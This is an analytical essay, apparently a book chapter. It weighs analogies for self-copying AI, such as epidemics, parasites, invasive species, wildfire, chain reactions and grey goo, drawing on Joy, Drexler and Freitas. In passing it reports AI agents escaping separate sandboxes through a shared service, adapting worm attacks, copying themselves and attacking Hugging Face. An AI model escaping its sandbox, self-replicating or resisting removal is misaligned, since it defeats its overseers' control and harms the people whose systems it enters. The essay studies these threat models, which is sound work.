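| Epidemic | A germ's genes | People who aren't immune | Immunity and isolation | Selection |
| Parasite | The parasite's genes | A living host | The host's defences, or its death | Selection |
| Invasive species | The species' genes | Food and space in a new habitat | Predators, climate and competitors | Selection |
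| Wildfire | Nothing, though its heat lights more fuel | Dry plants | Rain, gaps and burnt ground | It can't |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Neutrons, which are all alike | Uranium or plutonium | The amount and arrangement of the material | It can't |
| Grey goo | A machine and its instructions | Living matter or sunlight | Energy, scarce elements and waste heat | Selection or design, if its makers allow for them |
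| AI that spreads | Weights, an agent's files or a prompt | Compute, paid for or stolen | Suitable machines, running costs and removal | Design, and possibly selection |

The biggest difference between AI and the natural cases is in the last column, because people or the AI itself can change the copies on purpose. The Toronto worm, for example, chose a different attack for each machine, so it could adapt without generations of unsuitable copies dying out first.

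### Epidemics and parasites

The epidemic comparison works best for worms. A worm reaches a computer without the computer owner's consent, security updates do roughly what vaccines do, and the same equations describe both kinds of outbreak. The comparison leads people to propose quarantine, which also helps against worms.

The comparison with infectious disease misleads when people choose to install the AI. Suppose a company keeps doubling its advertising, and 1,000 people install its agent in the first month, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. They all install it because of the advertising, and none of them get it from another user. Somebody who assumed that each new user had caught the agent from an earlier one would estimate a reproduction number of 2 and wrongly conclude that protecting just over half of all computers would stop the growth. People would keep installing the agent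 on the unprotected computers for as long as the company advertised, even if all the existing users were isolated.

AI systems also differ from infections in that people may want them back. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned for its return. AI agents can also read what people write about them, as Tencent's agents apparently did with material volunteers had published. Health officials can usually announce their plans without helping a disease spread, but defenders against AI agents may have to keep some of theirs private.

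A parasite lives off a host and usually does better if the host survives for a while. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to kill rabbits, at first killed nearly all those it infected. Within a few years milder strains were common, because a rabbit that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on. WannaCry's harmless versions outlasted the original for a similar reason. Thinking of a spreading AI system as a parasite encourages people to live with it and expect it to become milder.

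That expectation may not hold for AI. An agent that can copy itself within an hour has little need for its host to last a month, and its operators may prefer a quick profit, like the thieves who resell stolen AI access. The word "parasite" also implies that the host gets nothing from the relationship. That fits a hijacked server, but it fits much less clearly the people who spread chatbot personas, some of whom thought they were helping.

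Parasites can appear in software without anyone designing them. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli began in 1953, in which numbers copied themselves across a computer's memory. Under his first rules, when two numbers were copied to the same place, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. He later made groups of numbers play a game for the contested places. In at least one run, a parasite evolved and stopped its hosts from improving at the game. But Barricelli had built copying and variation into the rules, and exact copies of a model's weights don't vary.

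### Invasive species and crops

In his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of robots with invasive species. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals took only a few thousand years to wipe out almost all the southern marsupials. He expected superior robots to affect humans similarly in a completely free market, where robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

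Moravec also gave the main reason this might not happen, which is that governments can tax the robots' industries and use the money to support people. Marsupials had no such institutions, and leaving them out is the comparison's main weakness. The argument about gradual disempowerment is stronger because it includes a possible explanation of how those institutions might fail.

People who compare self-spreading AI to invasive species tend to propose eradication, which can work on an island. Conservationists cleared South Georgia of rats by dropping poisoned bait across the infested areas, and the ocean helps keep new rats out. A company can do much the same with AI copies on an isolated network. On the open internet, defenders can't search every machine, so they may have to settle for keeping the number of copies down, as farmers do with weeds.

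AI that people install and maintain has more in common with a crop than with an invasive species, even though people introduced many invasive species on purpose, like the rabbits that a landowner released in Australia in 1859 to hunt. Joy quotes Amory and Hunter Lovins, who objected that genetic engineering "aligns the development of plants with their economic, not evolutionary, success". Much the same is true of commercial AI models. A company copies the models that sell and removes the ones nobody pays for from its servers, however well they might have survived alone.

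An AI model that thousands of businesses use is better compared to a widely grown crop than to an infectious disease. Nobody would quarantine a crop merely because it had spread across a continent, but they might worry about relying on a single variety, or about what people would eat if it failed. The equivalent questions for the model are how much businesses rely on it and what they would do if it failed.

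### Fires and chain reactions

A fire needs a continuous supply of fuel, so foresters clear strips of ground to stop it. Dividing a computer network into sections serves the same purpose, and people have to do both before the emergency. Unlike a fire, though, AI agents can search for a way across. OpenAI had put its agents into separate sandboxes, and they found a shared service through which they could reach each other. Burnt ground also needs time to grow new fuel, whereas a cleaned computer can catch the same worm again within minutes if nobody has fixed the flaw that let it in.

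In the online discussion of AI agents that copy themselves, one participant argued for tolerating clumsy early replicators because they might take the easiest money and leave less for more capable ones. Foresters use similar reasoning when they deliberately burn undergrowth so that a later fire has less to feed on. Eggsyntax saw some merit in the argument but thought there were probably less harmful ways to get the same benefit, such as securing badly protected cryptocurrency wallets.

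In a nuclear chain reaction, a splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits each one causes is like the reproduction number, and operators hold it at one to run a reactor at steady power. The comparison therefore appeals to people who want to control AI through its materials. It holds fairly well for advanced chips, which few companies can make, but fails for weights, because anyone who has them can copy them. Joy made the same distinction about ideas, which don't have to be mined or refined as uranium does.

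He also recounts how physicists on the atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and Edward Teller later said he had been able to dismiss the possibility entirely. No similar calculation could settle whether AI will spread because, unlike the properties of nitrogen, an agent's chance of copying itself changes with each new model, and so do the defences it meets.

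In *The Invisible Future*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy by pointing out that Einstein and Oppenheimer warned about nuclear technology, and neither was an enemy of science. More broadly, they argued that Joy focused on the technology and neglected how society would respond. Every comparison with a natural process has this weakness to some degree, because germs, rats and neutrons, unlike AI systems, don't have owners, customers or regulators.

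### Grey goo

Grey goo is the closest of these comparisons to AI because it also concerns a machine that copies itself. Its history began in 1948, when the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a machine with units for building and copying, and a third to coordinate them. The machine would carry its own description on a tape. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the machine would use the tape twice, first as instructions for building a new machine and then as data to copy, uninterpreted, onto the new machine's own tape. The description therefore wouldn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on without end.

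An AI model's weights also work in both ways. Processors run them as a model, and the model can send the same file to another machine, which doesn't require understanding what any of the numbers mean.

Von Neumann wanted machines that could pass on changes and eventually solve hard problems. Copying alone didn't interest him much. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes that crystals can copy themselves without becoming more complex. *Artificial life* (2021) distinguishes replicators that only copy themselves, those that also evolve, and those that make useful goods as they replicate. Von Neumann's machine was meant to be capable of all three, but his theory left out fuel, energy and repair. Much of the remaining uncertainty about self-copying AI concerns these same needs. AI has been shown to copy itself, but not to earn enough to cover its costs or to survive attempts to remove it.

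K. Eric Drexler turned the idea into a warning in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed nanotechnology that would build products atom by atom, and imagined a tiny replicator in a bottle of chemicals that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. There would be more than 68 billion replicators after ten hours, and they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals hadn't run out long before. He also described tough artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, a danger he called grey goo.

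Joy took up the warning in 2000. He wrote that a bomb explodes once but "one bot can become many", and he feared that individuals would be able to cause such a disaster with knowledge alone. Drexler had suggested an artificial immune system to destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy thought it might attack the living world. The same objection applies to releasing software to hunt a rogue AI. Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

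Joy considered self-copying software a much smaller danger, since at worst it could disable a machine or take down a network. That was already less reassuring by 2017, when WannaCry hit British hospitals. People had come to depend on networks for more of what they did in the physical world, even though software had gained no new physical powers.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that the fastest plausible replicators could in theory consume all life on Earth in under three hours, but would give off so much heat that people could detect them early. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months, which he thought was enough time to organise a defence.

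Some of the limits Freitas described for replicators have counterparts for AI. He calculated that a shortage of sulphur could make each replication take up to 41 times as long, because a replicator has to wait for its scarcest ingredient. For many AI models, the scarce ingredient is suitable GPUs. Other limits don't carry over. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would take nearly a month to reach the whole planet, but an agent's files can cross it in seconds. Heat would also be a poor warning, because a model spread across 15 television boxes would probably not warm any room enough for its owner to notice.

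Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments with self-replicating machines that could forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations because researchers needed them to prepare for the danger. That exemption made sense for a danger that required physical machines, but it would also exempt the AI experiments of 2026, in which the software itself replicated.

### Drexler's regret, and what it means for software

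Joy expected a breakthrough within about 20 years that would make Drexler's machines possible. More than 25 years later, nobody has built anything like grey goo. By 2004 Drexler had changed his emphasis, calling the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, though he still held that no physical law ruled it out.

His main reason was that nobody needed such machines. Researchers had found that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient in a factory whose parts could not replicate themselves. He wished he had described such a factory sooner, as a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet, so that people would not picture swarms. He argued that nobody would do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator without a commercial reason.

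Half of this argument applies to AI. A company that needs 1,000 copies of a model can start them from one stored file, so it has no need for a model that spreads without permission. Data centres are the equivalent of Drexler's factory. But the other half of the argument, that runaway replicators are hard to build, fails for software. Customers want most of the skills that an agent needs to copy itself, so developers can unintentionally train a model that is able to replicate.

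Drexler's argument has also always been weaker for people who want to cause harm, because they may accept an inefficient machine. They would have had to invent the nanotechnology first, whereas a criminal who wants a self-copying AI can start with model weights that are free to download and a rented chip.

Drexler also regretted the name. He had introduced the scenario because he feared that readers would see only the benefits of nanotechnology, and he still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the risks. But "grey goo" was too catchy, and it came to dominate people's idea of nanotechnology. Researchers in loosely related fields then tried to escape the association, and some wrongly denied that the original ideas were possible. Drexler thought both the fear and the denials had held back research and discussion.

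Dramatic stories about AI could easily distract from more mundane risks. Headlines about models taking over smart ovens draw attention away from agents that misuse ordinary company accounts, which is part of the objection to the word "rogue". Readers who discover that a headline exaggerated may also dismiss the experiment behind it. But Drexler could call grey goo a distraction partly because nobody had a working replicator. Palisade and the Toronto group have working ones, so calling self-copying AI a distraction requires evidence about how it would fare outside the laboratory.

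The reason of Drexler's that applies best to AI is his view that the chief danger lies in what people choose to do with powerful technologies while they compete, including the consequences they don't intend. People wrote and launched the Skynet agent, and OpenAI chose to switch off its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but no person chose Hugging Face as the target. Drexler's machines would only have carried out their makers' designs or malfunctioned, whereas an AI agent can work out a plan that its makers never considered.
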